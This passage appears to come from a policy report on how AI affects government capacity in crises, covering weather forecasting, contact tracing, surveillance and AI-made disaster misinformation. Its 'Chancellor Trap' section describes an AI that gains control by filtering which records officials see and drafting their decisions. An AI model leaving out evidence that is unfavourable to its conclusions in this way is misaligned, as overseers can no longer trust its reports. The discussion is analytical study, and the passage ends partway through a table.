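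Forecasters' judgement may still improve on the software's. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) cites 2018 research in which forecasters working with automated guidance predicted severe weather better than the guidance alone. AI has improved much since then, so their advantage may be smaller now. Weather services still use forecasters to test new models. *AICON* (2026), which presents an AI version of Germany's global weather model, reports that forecasters have compared the AI model's output with that of other models since September 2025. It calls this manual checking essential before a weather service fully adopts a model. If a service's forecasters lost the skill to do these checks, it would have to rely on the developer's own tests.

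### Fewer forecasters and better models

The US National Weather Service lost more than 600 employees in 2025, about 15% of its staff, as the Trump administration made cuts across the federal workforce and offered early retirement to all federal employees. AI did not cause the losses. The service's parent agency, NOAA, launched its new suite of AI models only on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

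Some of the shortage predated the cuts. Scientific American's *Summer Brings Hurricanes, Tornadoes and Extreme Heat* reports that the service was about 5% below its ideal staffing before the cuts and about 19% below afterwards. The Omaha office had been missing five of its 13 forecasters for three years, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Balloon launches return to Omaha NWS Office following national policy change* (2025).

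The cuts reduced the service's experience as well as its headcount, because many of those who left took early retirement. In 2025, 30 of the service's 122 forecast offices had no meteorologist-in-charge, normally the most experienced official there, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. The service also lost technicians who maintain its radars.

Rehiring began within months. Mary Glackin, a former senior NOAA official, told Michigan Public (2025) that this amounted to admitting the cuts had gone too far. Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*, reports that the service got permission to hire 450 people and had hired about 274 by June 2026. It was still more than 300 employees short of its level at the start of 2025. Most of the new posts are entry-level, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced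 staff, missing data*. The service therefore still has entry-level jobs, but many of the people who would have trained the recruits have left.

Health and emergency agencies shrank too. In March 2025, HHS announced plans to cut its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000, including about 2,400 jobs at CDC, though it later reversed some dismissals. GAO found that FEMA's workforce fell by nearly a tenth in the first five months of that year. AI was not the main reason for these cuts either.

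### The missing balloons

The weather service normally launches balloons twice a day from about 100 sites. The balloons measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as they rise. In March 2025, short of staff, the service reduced or stopped launches at eight sites, according to ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*. By July 2026, more than 25 sites were routinely launching their morning balloon around midday. These changes might matter because balloons did more to reduce errors in 24-hour forecasts across the Northern Hemisphere than aircraft data or any single satellite instrument, according to a NASA analysis cited by ARLnow.

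On 13 April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after the local weather office had forecast no chance of any that afternoon. Several weather balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning, which could have contributed to the error, *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* reports (Dineen, 2026). A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts says the weather service issued a tornado watch only 30 minutes before the first touchdown (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). Forecasters also missed some tornadoes when they had data from every balloon, so this one error is weak evidence that the launch problems made forecasts worse.

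A NOAA spokesperson told Harvey that the agency's models show "no evidence of overall degradation" from the changes in launch times. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025, found that the service's global model did become less accurate between 2024 and 2025, but he couldn't tell whether the balloons were responsible. The service had not done the detailed study that would settle this. Experts told Harvey that the service's forecasts of the deadly Texas floods in 2025 were accurate.

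Normal morning weather balloon launches resumed across the mainland on 1 November 2026, although gaps in Alaska apparently continued. In *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, Gerard (2026) calls the evidence of harm to the models mixed, but says the missing data had made many forecasters less confident in their analyses and in the models' output. Lower confidence could delay a warning even when the model is right.

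NOAA's leaders describe the same period as one of modernisation. In March 2026, Taylor Jordan, the official responsible for forecasting, told Congress about faster AI models, a reorganisation to reduce bureaucracy, and purchases of commercial data that "fill gaps" in the federal network. *Written Testimony of Taylor Jordan* (Jordan, 2026) does not mention the staff losses. Some of these purchases outsource data collection. According to The Daily Climate's *Staffing cuts push NOAA to buy weather data*, companies such as WindBorne Systems sell NOAA measurements from their balloons but keep the balloons themselves. NOAA gets data it would otherwise lack, but fewer of its own staff may know how to collect it.

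### Why AI forecasts still need balloons

Better AI cannot simply replace missing measurements, because any forecast has to start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Weather services produce this estimate, called an analysis, by running a physics-based model and correcting it with readings from balloons, satellites, aircraft and ground stations. Most AI weather models were trained on reanalyses, which are archives made by applying the same method to past decades.

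NOAA's main AI model shows both kinds of dependence. Engineers built it by taking Google DeepMind's GraphCast and training it further on NOAA's analyses and European archives (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). NOAA also runs a set of 31 AI forecasts to show the range of possible weather, starting from the same conditions as its physics-based set. The main AI model uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart, but people still have to launch weather balloons and maintain the physics-based model. Some people in the field interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) regarded the early AI models as, at best, efficient imitations of the physics-based ones.

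Developers are reducing this dependence. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest model, which produces a new forecast every hour. The model takes in satellite images directly, but it still needs an analysis as well. During development, it made large errors in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The engineers fixed much of the problem by adding values from the physics-based archives to the training data.

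Microsoft has gone further with ObsCast, a regional system that uses no data from physics-based models. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ObsCast beat conventional models on surface weather such as wind and humidity up to 18 hours ahead in the United States and Europe. It was less accurate near the Canadian border, where it lacked continuous information about weather arriving from outside its area. Its inputs include observations from balloons, radar, satellites and ground stations. A government might one day do without a physics model, but it would still need these observations and the people who collect them.

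### England's Test and Trace

England's COVID-19 testing and contact-tracing programme shows how much a government may have to buy when it lacks staff. NHS Test and Trace, which began in May 2020, had a budget of £37 billion over two years and spent £13.5 billion in the first. In March 2021, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the programme still employed about 2,500 consultants at an average of roughly £1,100 a day each. Most of the money went on testing, so consultants were a small part of the cost, but they held many of the jobs in which civil servants could have learned to run such a system.

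A Cabinet Office minister, Theodore Agnew, wrote in a leaked 2020 letter that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its best people of challenging work. In October 2021, the committee complained again that the programme relied too heavily on consultants.

At first, the government also made little use of expertise it already had. Public health teams in local councils had traced contacts in outbreaks of other diseases, but the main system relied on national call centres run by the companies Serco and Sitel. By mid-June 2020, call handlers were actively working for only about 1% of their paid hours. Many councils later set up their own teams to find people the national system couldn't reach.

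Test and Trace fits the argument of *The Big Con* but doesn't prove it. England began the pandemic with fewer than 300 contact tracers, and no health service keeps enough permanent staff to test a whole country. Relying on consultants may have been a result of earlier weakness rather than its cause, and without them the programme would probably have grown more slowly. The stronger criticism is that the programme still depended on consultants a year later, when there had been time to recruit and train replacements.

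### The Chancellor Trap

A government that has lost expertise may also be slower to notice its own mistakes. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI with the officials who controlled the flow of documents to China's emperors. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and with it much of the power to govern. Niu fears that AI could gain similar influence by choosing which records an official sees and drafting the decision. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it.

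Niu tested part of this idea with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Countries were less likely to have any AI failure recorded in the public AI Incident Database after their governments had moved more services online, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the index of online services runs from 0 to 1, as the UN publishes it, a rise of 0.1 went with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident that year. A second method gave a significant result but could use only six countries. Among countries with recorded incidents, online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents.

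Niu cautions that the database contains only failures that became public, so it measures how visible failures are, not how common. A government that prevents failures would look the same as one that hides them, and Niu says the data cannot rule out that more capable governments are simply safer. The database also covers companies' AI as well as governments', and an index of online services does not measure how much AI officials use. The test is therefore weak evidence about AI inside government and no evidence about whether officials are losing skills.

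Niu's case studies are more persuasive. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts it calculated by averaging their yearly income across fortnights, much as Michigan's system averaged quarterly wages. Niu argues that automation kept the cabinet from seeing the harm the scheme was causing. But victims and journalists were publicising wrongful debts by early 2017, and the government kept using the method until late 2019. Ministers had the information, so the larger failure in this case was not acting on it.

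One practical remedy Niu proposes is for software to record which documents it found but left out when preparing a case for an official, and why. Auditors could then check whether it regularly omitted evidence in the citizen's favour, but they would need to know the work well enough to recognise what was missing.

### Can AI preserve expertise?

AI can also pass expertise on. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they used it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors in Poland who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

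Stronger evidence comes from a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant trained on past conversations, including those of its best agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 agents and found that those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with newer and less skilled agents gaining the most. When the assistant unexpectedly stopped working, agents who had used it were still faster than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. However, customer support is far more repetitive than disaster response, and an assistant can only copy experts who left good records.

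Cheap AI models could also help weather services that have never had much expertise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that regional organisations could build forecasts from local observations without paying for a traditional forecasting system. They have tested the approach only in the United States and Europe, which have dense networks of instruments.

How an agency uses AI probably determines whether its staff learn from it or come to depend on it. Junior forecasters who write their own forecast before seeing the model's get practice and quick feedback, while those who only approve its output get much less of either. An agency could find out which is happening by having staff do some of their work without AI every few months and tracking the results, as the Norwegian researchers did with doctors. The US weather service is well placed to try this because hundreds of recruits are starting at about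 the same time as its new models.

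## Does seeing its population in detail help a state in a crisis?

Even expert emergency staff cannot rescue, vaccinate or pay people they don't know about. A government needs records of who lives where, and in a pandemic it may also want to know where infected people have been and whom they met. Such records can save lives, but officials can also use them to control people. Anyone who fears that may avoid getting tested or leave their phone at home.

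The political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for how far a state can see, count and classify its people and territory. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that simplified records make a society governable, but that disaster can follow when rulers try to make the society match the records.

### What simplified records leave out

Scott summarised the book in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. One example is a Connecticut road that links the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so local drivers know from the name where it goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who heard that name would not know where to send help. The state's name for the road, Route 77, is unambiguous.

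Scott's main warning comes from forestry. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests by the timber they could sell, leaving out the plants that villagers used for fodder, medicine and thatch. Foresters then planted new forests to suit the measurements, with trees of the same species and age in straight rows. The new forests produced steady yields for nearly a century. Then growth declined, because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil fertile. Storms and disease also did more damage to the identical trees.

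Scott argues that legibility alone does not cause catastrophe. In his account, the worst state-made disasters of the twentieth century, such as Soviet collectivisation, combined four conditions: an administrative ordering of nature and society, a "high-modernist" confidence that experts can redesign social life scientifically, an authoritarian state willing to impose the design by force, and a civil society too weak to resist. In the book's chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he writes that the ideology supplies the desire and the modern state supplies the means. An emergency can push even a democracy some way towards the last two conditions, because governments take extra powers and restrict gatherings.

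Planners in these cases also ignored what Scott called mētis, the practical knowledge people gain from long experience of a particular place or task. Harbour pilots have it, and crews who put out oil-well fires need it because no two fires are alike. In a flood, it might be a neighbour's knowledge of which bridge goes underwater first and who can't manage the stairs.

However, people the state cannot see are not necessarily free. The economist Brad DeLong made this objection in *perhaps sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to Scott. He describes a late Roman landlord, Flavius Apion, whose private enforcers beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian worried about such enforcers but could not stop them, partly because Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. Better records would have helped the tenants only if someone other than Apion had acted on them.

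### Does AI answer Scott?

Older administrations recorded only a few standard facts about each person, partly because clerks couldn't handle more. Machine learning discards much less information, as Farrell and Fourcade (2023) acknowledge in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. It can sort people into much narrower categories and change the categories as new data arrive. For example, Togo had no register of its poor but could use phone records to decide whom to pay.

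Language models might recover some of the context too. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "thin" descriptions, such as a number or a ticked box, with "thick" ones that explain what an action means to the people involved. A form might record that a farmer refused to evacuate, while an interview might reveal that the farmer stayed to guard the family's cattle, in which case the government should send a barge for the animals. Officials couldn't read thousands of such interviews during a flood, but an LLM could. Kommers and colleagues present this as a direction for research, and say developers still have to find ways to preserve context and keep conflicting interpretations.

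More capable software could also be fairer. Bullock and colleagues point out that American tax authorities have audited many low-income people who claim one tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich and allow for unusual circumstances.

The main reply is that someone still has to choose the goal. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) describes AI systems that run policy experiments and adjust the policy towards objectives that policymakers set. If the Prussian foresters had given such a system data on every plant and insect but set it to maximise timber sales, it might have kept the undergrowth that trees need, but keeping the villagers' medicinal plants would not have served that goal.

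Farrell and Fourcade add that people find it harder to contest categories they cannot see. American lenders once refused loans to whole Black neighbourhoods, a pattern that was visible on a map. A modern credit model may use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level, so a rejected borrower may not know what to dispute.

Some local knowledge may also vanish when officials try to record it. *Metis AI* (2026) calls such knowledge "constitutive metis" and argues that more data cannot capture it. For instance, neighbours might tell a trusted nurse that someone is hiding a fever, but stop if the nurse had to enter the person's name in a database.

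Agencies may also leave what they don't want to hear out of their records. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines public documents from three cases in which agencies consulted communities about AI. It finds that the documents kept comments that fitted official categories but omitted those that would have most limited the state's power. Three cases can't show how common this is, and officials may have listened to objections they didn't write down. But an LLM that read only the documents could not recover what was missing. AI therefore weakens Scott's complaint about lost detail much more than the complaint about who decides what the detail is used for.

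### Three ways to trace an infection

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected, so that they can isolate or get tested. South Korea, China and England used very different systems for this during the pandemic. (England shared its app with Wales.)

| | South Korea's tracing system | China's health codes | England and Wales app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Phone locations, card payments, venue check-ins | Travel, contacts, tests and health forms, varying by city | Bluetooth signals between phones |
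| What officials could see | A named patient's movements | A named person's colour and records | Anonymous totals |
| Could people opt out? | Not from phone and card checks | Hardly, because shops and transport required a code | Yes |
| Infections averted | No direct estimate | No reliable estimate | About 1 million in a year |

South Korean investigators first interviewed patients, then checked their accounts against other records. From March 2020, they used the Epidemic Investigation Support System, which combined phone locations with card payments and could work out a person's movements within ten minutes, according to *National Disaster Management System*. The land ministry built the system in about a month, helped by the government's existing "smart city" data platform. *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies* describes a separate system that used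 overseas roaming data to identify arrivals from high-risk places.

In a survey of 190 contact tracers, 86% found card payment records useful and 83% found QR-code check-ins useful, but only 21% found handwritten visitor logs useful (Gong, Moon and Jung, 2022, *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*). A card record usually identifies only the person who paid, while a QR code can identify everyone in the group who has a smartphone. Only about a tenth of the country's tracers answered, and the survey measured their opinions, not how many infections the tools prevented.

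*COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* reports that by July 2021 investigators had failed to find the source of 21.4% of South Korea's cases, compared with 60.9% in Japan, which was more reluctant to use personal records. This suggests that South Korea traced infections better, but the two countries also differed in testing, staffing and case numbers. The figures also don't show whether finding the source of a case prevented further infections.

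China's health codes began in Hangzhou in February 2020 and spread to other cities through the payment and messaging apps Alipay and WeChat. A green code let people move around, while yellow or red usually meant quarantine. Cities set their own rules, and people often could not find out why their colour had changed. The number of infections the codes prevented is hard to estimate because China used them alongside lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders.

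The app in England and Wales worked without collecting names. Phones that came close to each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and agreed to alert others, the app published that phone's recent codes. Every other phone then checked the list for codes it had received and calculated a risk score based on how close the contact was and how long it lasted. If the score crossed a threshold, the app advised the owner to isolate.

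Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimate that these alerts averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in the app's first year. The app sent 7 million alerts, or roughly seven for each case averted. In late 2020, only 5% to 7% of people who received an alert later reported a positive test. The share who were infected was higher, because many never took a test, but most people the app advised to isolate were probably uninfected.

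The researchers could not observe how much people cut their contacts after an alert, and their estimate of cases averted ranges from 450,000 to 1.4 million depending on what they assume. An unplanned experiment gives the estimate some support. When the developers lowered the app's risk threshold in October 2020, it sent 2.9 times as many alerts per case, and an earlier study found that its estimated benefit rose by a similar factor. Kendall and colleagues were not fully independent, since the team included staff from the agency that ran the app and from an engineering firm that helped build it. The app also handled surges better than human tracers, who reached fewer contacts per patient when cases rose.

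None of the three relied much on AI. South Korea's system was mainly a data platform, and investigators decided whom to contact. In 2021 the city of Bucheon announced a pilot of facial recognition on its security cameras, but by then the main system had been running for more than a year. China's codes seem to have applied fixed rules to combined records, although the authorities published few details. Greece's Eva, which did use machine learning, needed much less personal data than the South Korean or Chinese systems.

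### When officials use health data for something else

In April 2022, several rural banks in China's Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Many planned to protest that June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, but their health codes turned red, which barred them from transport and public buildings. Some had never entered the city and had only scanned a photograph of a Zhengzhou check-in code. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without a health reason, and the city punished five officials.

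Singapore's misuse was milder. Its contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, also used Bluetooth, and a minister had said that the government would use the data only for tracing. In January 2021, the government told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime.

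Enrollment in TraceTogether still rose to about nine in ten residents. This doesn't show that people continued to trust it, because the government was making the app or a similar token compulsory for entry to many public places. A government that compels people to take part can collect data even if they don't trust it much. But compulsion also gives them reasons to leave the phone at home, hide symptoms or avoid a test.

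The effect of fear on compliance was clearer in Seoul. In May 2020, the virus spread through nightclubs in the Itaewon district. Some of the clubs were popular with gay men, who feared that tracing would expose them. Gong and colleagues report that investigators could reach only 41% of the people listed in one club's handwritten log. Seoul began offering anonymous tests, and the health ministry introduced QR-code check-ins that made it harder to give a false name. The companies that issued the codes held people's names, and a public agency held the records of their visits. Health authorities requested and combined the two only after an infection, and the system automatically deleted the data after four weeks.

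Voluntary systems lose much of their value when even a modest share of people drop out. A Bluetooth app records a meeting only if both people use it. If a quarter of the population used it and met others at random, the app would record about 6% of meetings (0.25 × 0.25). If only half of infected users then agreed to alert their contacts, about 3% of infected people's meetings would lead to an alert. In practice, users probably met each other more often than chance would predict. In England and Wales, between 40% and 55% of users who tested positive agreed to send alerts. After a wave of alerts in summer 2021, which newspapers called the "pingdemic", the number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million to 10.6 million in three months. Annoyance may have mattered more than distrust in this decline, because the app gave officials almost no information about its users.

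### The case for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a much stronger reason for surveillance than catching ordinary criminals. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been helpful or mixed, but humanity may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could build one from household parts, a few people among billions probably would, and every city would be at risk.

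Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology could survive only by getting much better at stopping individuals before they act, at coordinating between governments, or both. He illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build this system now, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant hold power permanently.

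The argument depends on stopping almost every attacker. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, or 800 people worldwide. A system that caught 99% of them would still miss eight. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would raise about 8 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in 10,000 would be right. Officers would have to investigate millions of innocent people or ignore so many alarms that they missed real attackers.

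Criminals would also have AI. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to monitor people while individuals use it to create false identities and hide their activities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users would give governments even more activity to check. Easier monitoring could also let governments enforce every minor rule, including those that lawmakers expected officers to enforce with discretion.

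Governments could monitor dangerous materials instead of monitoring everyone. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders for the genes of known pathogens, which affects a small number of customers. Bostrom also favours measures like this, but they would fail if the ingredients were common household items. Another option is "structured transparency", which Bullock and colleagues describe as ways to share particular facts without revealing a whole dataset. The English app did something similar when it alerted contacts without naming them. But it depended on people choosing to use it, and an attacker would switch it off.

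For now, Bostrom's argument gives governments a reason to prepare for a possible danger, while abuses such as Zhengzhou's have already happened. His argument would be much stronger if biologists or engineers discovered an easy way to kill millions and nobody could control the ingredients. Even then, monitoring citizens would not protect them from a government that used the weapon itself.

### A state that needs its citizens less

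Surveillance helps people in a crisis only if the state wants to protect them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states want to protect people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded by oil revenue rather than taxes can rule with less attention to its citizens.

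AI could make governments less dependent on their people in several ways. If machines did most of the work, governments could tax the profits of AI companies and rely less on taxing wages. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders or side with protesters. Generous payments to people without jobs would keep them fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments would also give the state more leverage over them. Competition with other states and the wish to save money would push governments towards these changes even if no ruler planned them.

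By this reasoning, even a selfish ruler now has a reason to stop an epidemic, because sick workers pay less tax. If most of the revenue came from data centres, an epidemic in a poor province would cost the treasury much less. Rulers would still fear catching the disease themselves, so their incentive to act would weaken most for disasters that don't reach the capital, such as a distant flood.

Oil is an imperfect comparison. Norway grew rich from it and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic, although other political scientists dispute this. Voters can also remove a government that neglects them, whether or not it needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that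 elections may continue but have less effect, as politicians rely on AI for advice and citizens lose bargaining power.

Labour still earns about 60% of national income in the United States, so this worry mostly applies to a much more automated economy. But some of the tools already exist. Officials in Zhengzhou kept depositors away by changing entries in a database, without needing police to turn back people who had lost their savings. When about 1,000 depositors protested in the city a month later, though, plainclothes security men were willing to beat them.

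## Does AI corrupt the information that governments act on?

During a disaster, officials rely on photographs, phone calls, sensors and other agencies' reports to learn what has happened, such as which bridge has collapsed. They often have to act before they can check this information. AI could corrupt it in three ways: outsiders can use AI to make convincing fakes, the government's own AI tools can make errors, and people may dismiss genuine evidence because they have seen so many fakes.

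### A bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was intact, but the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

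The picture was probably made with AI, but this is less certain than many accounts suggest. Peter Hendy, the rail minister, called it AI-generated in a written answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Five days earlier, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS, said that AI was only suspected, that the picture's origin was unverified and that no formal investigation had begun. Someone with ordinary editing software could have made a similar picture, though it would have taken more skill.

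Hendy said Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. In these cases it slows or stops trains and sends staff to inspect. Meanwhile, it checks the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

Stopping the trains was probably the right decision even if staff suspected a hoax. A simple rule is to stop them if:

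Chance the report is true × cost of ignoring a true report > cost of stopping

If a train crash would do 10,000 times as much harm as a short closure, stopping the trains is worthwhile whenever the chance of real damage is above one in 10,000. A careful operator who reasons this way is easy to exploit, because almost any plausible picture of damage is enough to make them stop the trains.

One fake led Network Rail to carry out an inspection, but many fakes after a serious earthquake could delay urgent inspections and lead to deaths. As an invented example, suppose inspectors can visit 20 bridges a day and receive 20 damage reports, half of them true. They can check them all on the first day. If hoaxers add 180 equally convincing fakes, the inspections take ten days, and a damaged bridge waits about five days on average. Cameras and sensors would help staff rule out many of the fakes sooner.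 Network Rail also had time to send someone to look, whereas officers who receive a missile warning may have only minutes.

### Fake videos of Hurricane Melissa

When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the news agency AFP found dozens of AI-generated videos of the storm, most with the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* describes invented newscasts and floods. Other videos showed people with strong Jamaican accents partying or jet skiing, which made the storm seem less dangerous. Many viewers seemed to believe the videos despite the watermark. Under a clip of an old man refusing to "move for a little breeze", one person prayed for the man's home and mango tree.

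Other clips showed sharks in a hotel pool and Kingston's airport in ruins. Chan and Sobhan (2025) report in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* that such videos drew millions of views. The AI expert Henry Ajder told them that most of the makers seemed to want clicks, and that a video with millions of views might earn a few thousand dollars. Makers like these have a reason to produce more fakes in every disaster, even though they aren't trying to mislead the government.

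The fakes reached some people whose job is to check facts. The Miami Herald reports that the New Zealand Herald published a fake picture of a damaged Jamaican hospital before removing it. Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said she had seen many fakes in her own WhatsApp groups, and she and other ministers held a briefing to give "correct information". Amy McGovern, a meteorology professor, told AFP that such content would eventually lead to loss of life and property. Her fear is reasonable, but neither news agency identified anyone who stayed in danger because of a video, or any aid that went to the wrong place. Jamaica's disaster agency also had satellite damage maps, which would have made it harder for a single fake picture to mislead it.

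Similar videos have appeared in other emergencies. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) reports that during tsunami alerts around the Pacific in July 2025, AI-made clips of giant waves drew millions of views before moderators and fact-checkers could respond. *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) describes a mixture of AI-made and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found viral videos in the United States with made-up severe weather alerts for individual states. False alerts may be more harmful than a picture of sharks, because people who act on several of them may ignore a real one.

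Dangerous rumours can spread without AI, however. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui in Hawaii, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Another rumour was that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which gave anyone who believed it a reason not to apply. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) also blames social media companies for abandoning fact-checking, politicians for misrepresenting disasters, and staff cuts at government agencies. AI makes convincing pictures easier to make, but these other problems would remain without it.

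### Errors in official maps and reports

Jamaica's minister urged people to listen to official channels, but that advice helps only if those channels are accurate. A US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho that included two towns that don't exist, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". A spokeswoman for the service told the Washington Post that a local office had used AI to make the base map and that it "inadvertently displayed illegible city names" (Mellen, *‘Whata Bod’*).

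The office posted the map on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. The winds were mild, so the error probably did little harm beyond embarrassment. A forecast from the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, also contained misspelled place names and carried the logo of Google's Gemini, but the service did not confirm that AI had made it. The service said that it does not commonly use AI in material for the public, but does not prohibit it.

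A plausible error is more dangerous than an absurd one like "Whata Bod" because residents have no easy way to spot it. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about it from a meteorologist. She says in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) that the chatbot did what the manager wanted but the result "was not meteorologically accurate". Her account is second-hand and doesn't mention anyone acting on the graphic.

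Myers and most other experts think staff in state and local disaster offices already use generative AI widely, even though most agencies don't permit it. If so, a ban may mainly encourage staff to hide their use, making colleagues less likely to check the output.

False evidence has also reached national health policy. In May 2025, the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, from a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news outlet NOTUS found that it cited studies that do not exist. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said there were "some formatting issues" and that the report would be updated, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that a new version replaced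 seven invented citations, five with different references and two with real studies by the researchers it had falsely credited.

Leavitt declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI to write the report, but there are strong signs that someone did. Marler's *MAHA and AI* quotes a Washington Post article in which AI experts said some citations appeared to be AI-generated. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once, and some contained stray text that suggested AI use. The seven invented citations were only about 1% of the footnotes, but officials who wanted to rely on the report would have had to check every footnote to find them. The report was about chronic disease, but the health department that Kennedy runs also handles pandemics, when its staff would have much less time for such checks.

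Simple software can catch some of these errors by checking whether a cited study exists or whether a town is on the map. But checking the wind forecast requires a meteorologist, so an agency that has lost its experts can still miss the more dangerous errors.

Bad advice that a chatbot gives to a member of the public could be even harder to catch. When an agency posts a false map, thousands of people see it and someone may complain. If a chatbot wrongly tells one family they can stay in an evacuation zone, forecasters and reporters may never see the answer.

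### Can people tell real pictures from fakes?

Most experiments on whether people can spot AI-generated images have used portraits or everyday scenes, and people do poorly when the fakes are good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people shown deliberately difficult pictures were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people in conditions closer to those of an emergency. Some participants saw everyday pictures and others saw pictures of subjects such as wars, disasters and public health. Some of the pictures had passed through messaging and social media apps, which compress them and blur the details. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested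 32 US intelligence analysts on pictures of people. The table shows the share of each kind of picture that participants labelled correctly.

| Study and group | AI pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues, everyday pictures | 58% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues, news subjects, including disasters | 40% | 79% |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts before training | 78% | 67% |

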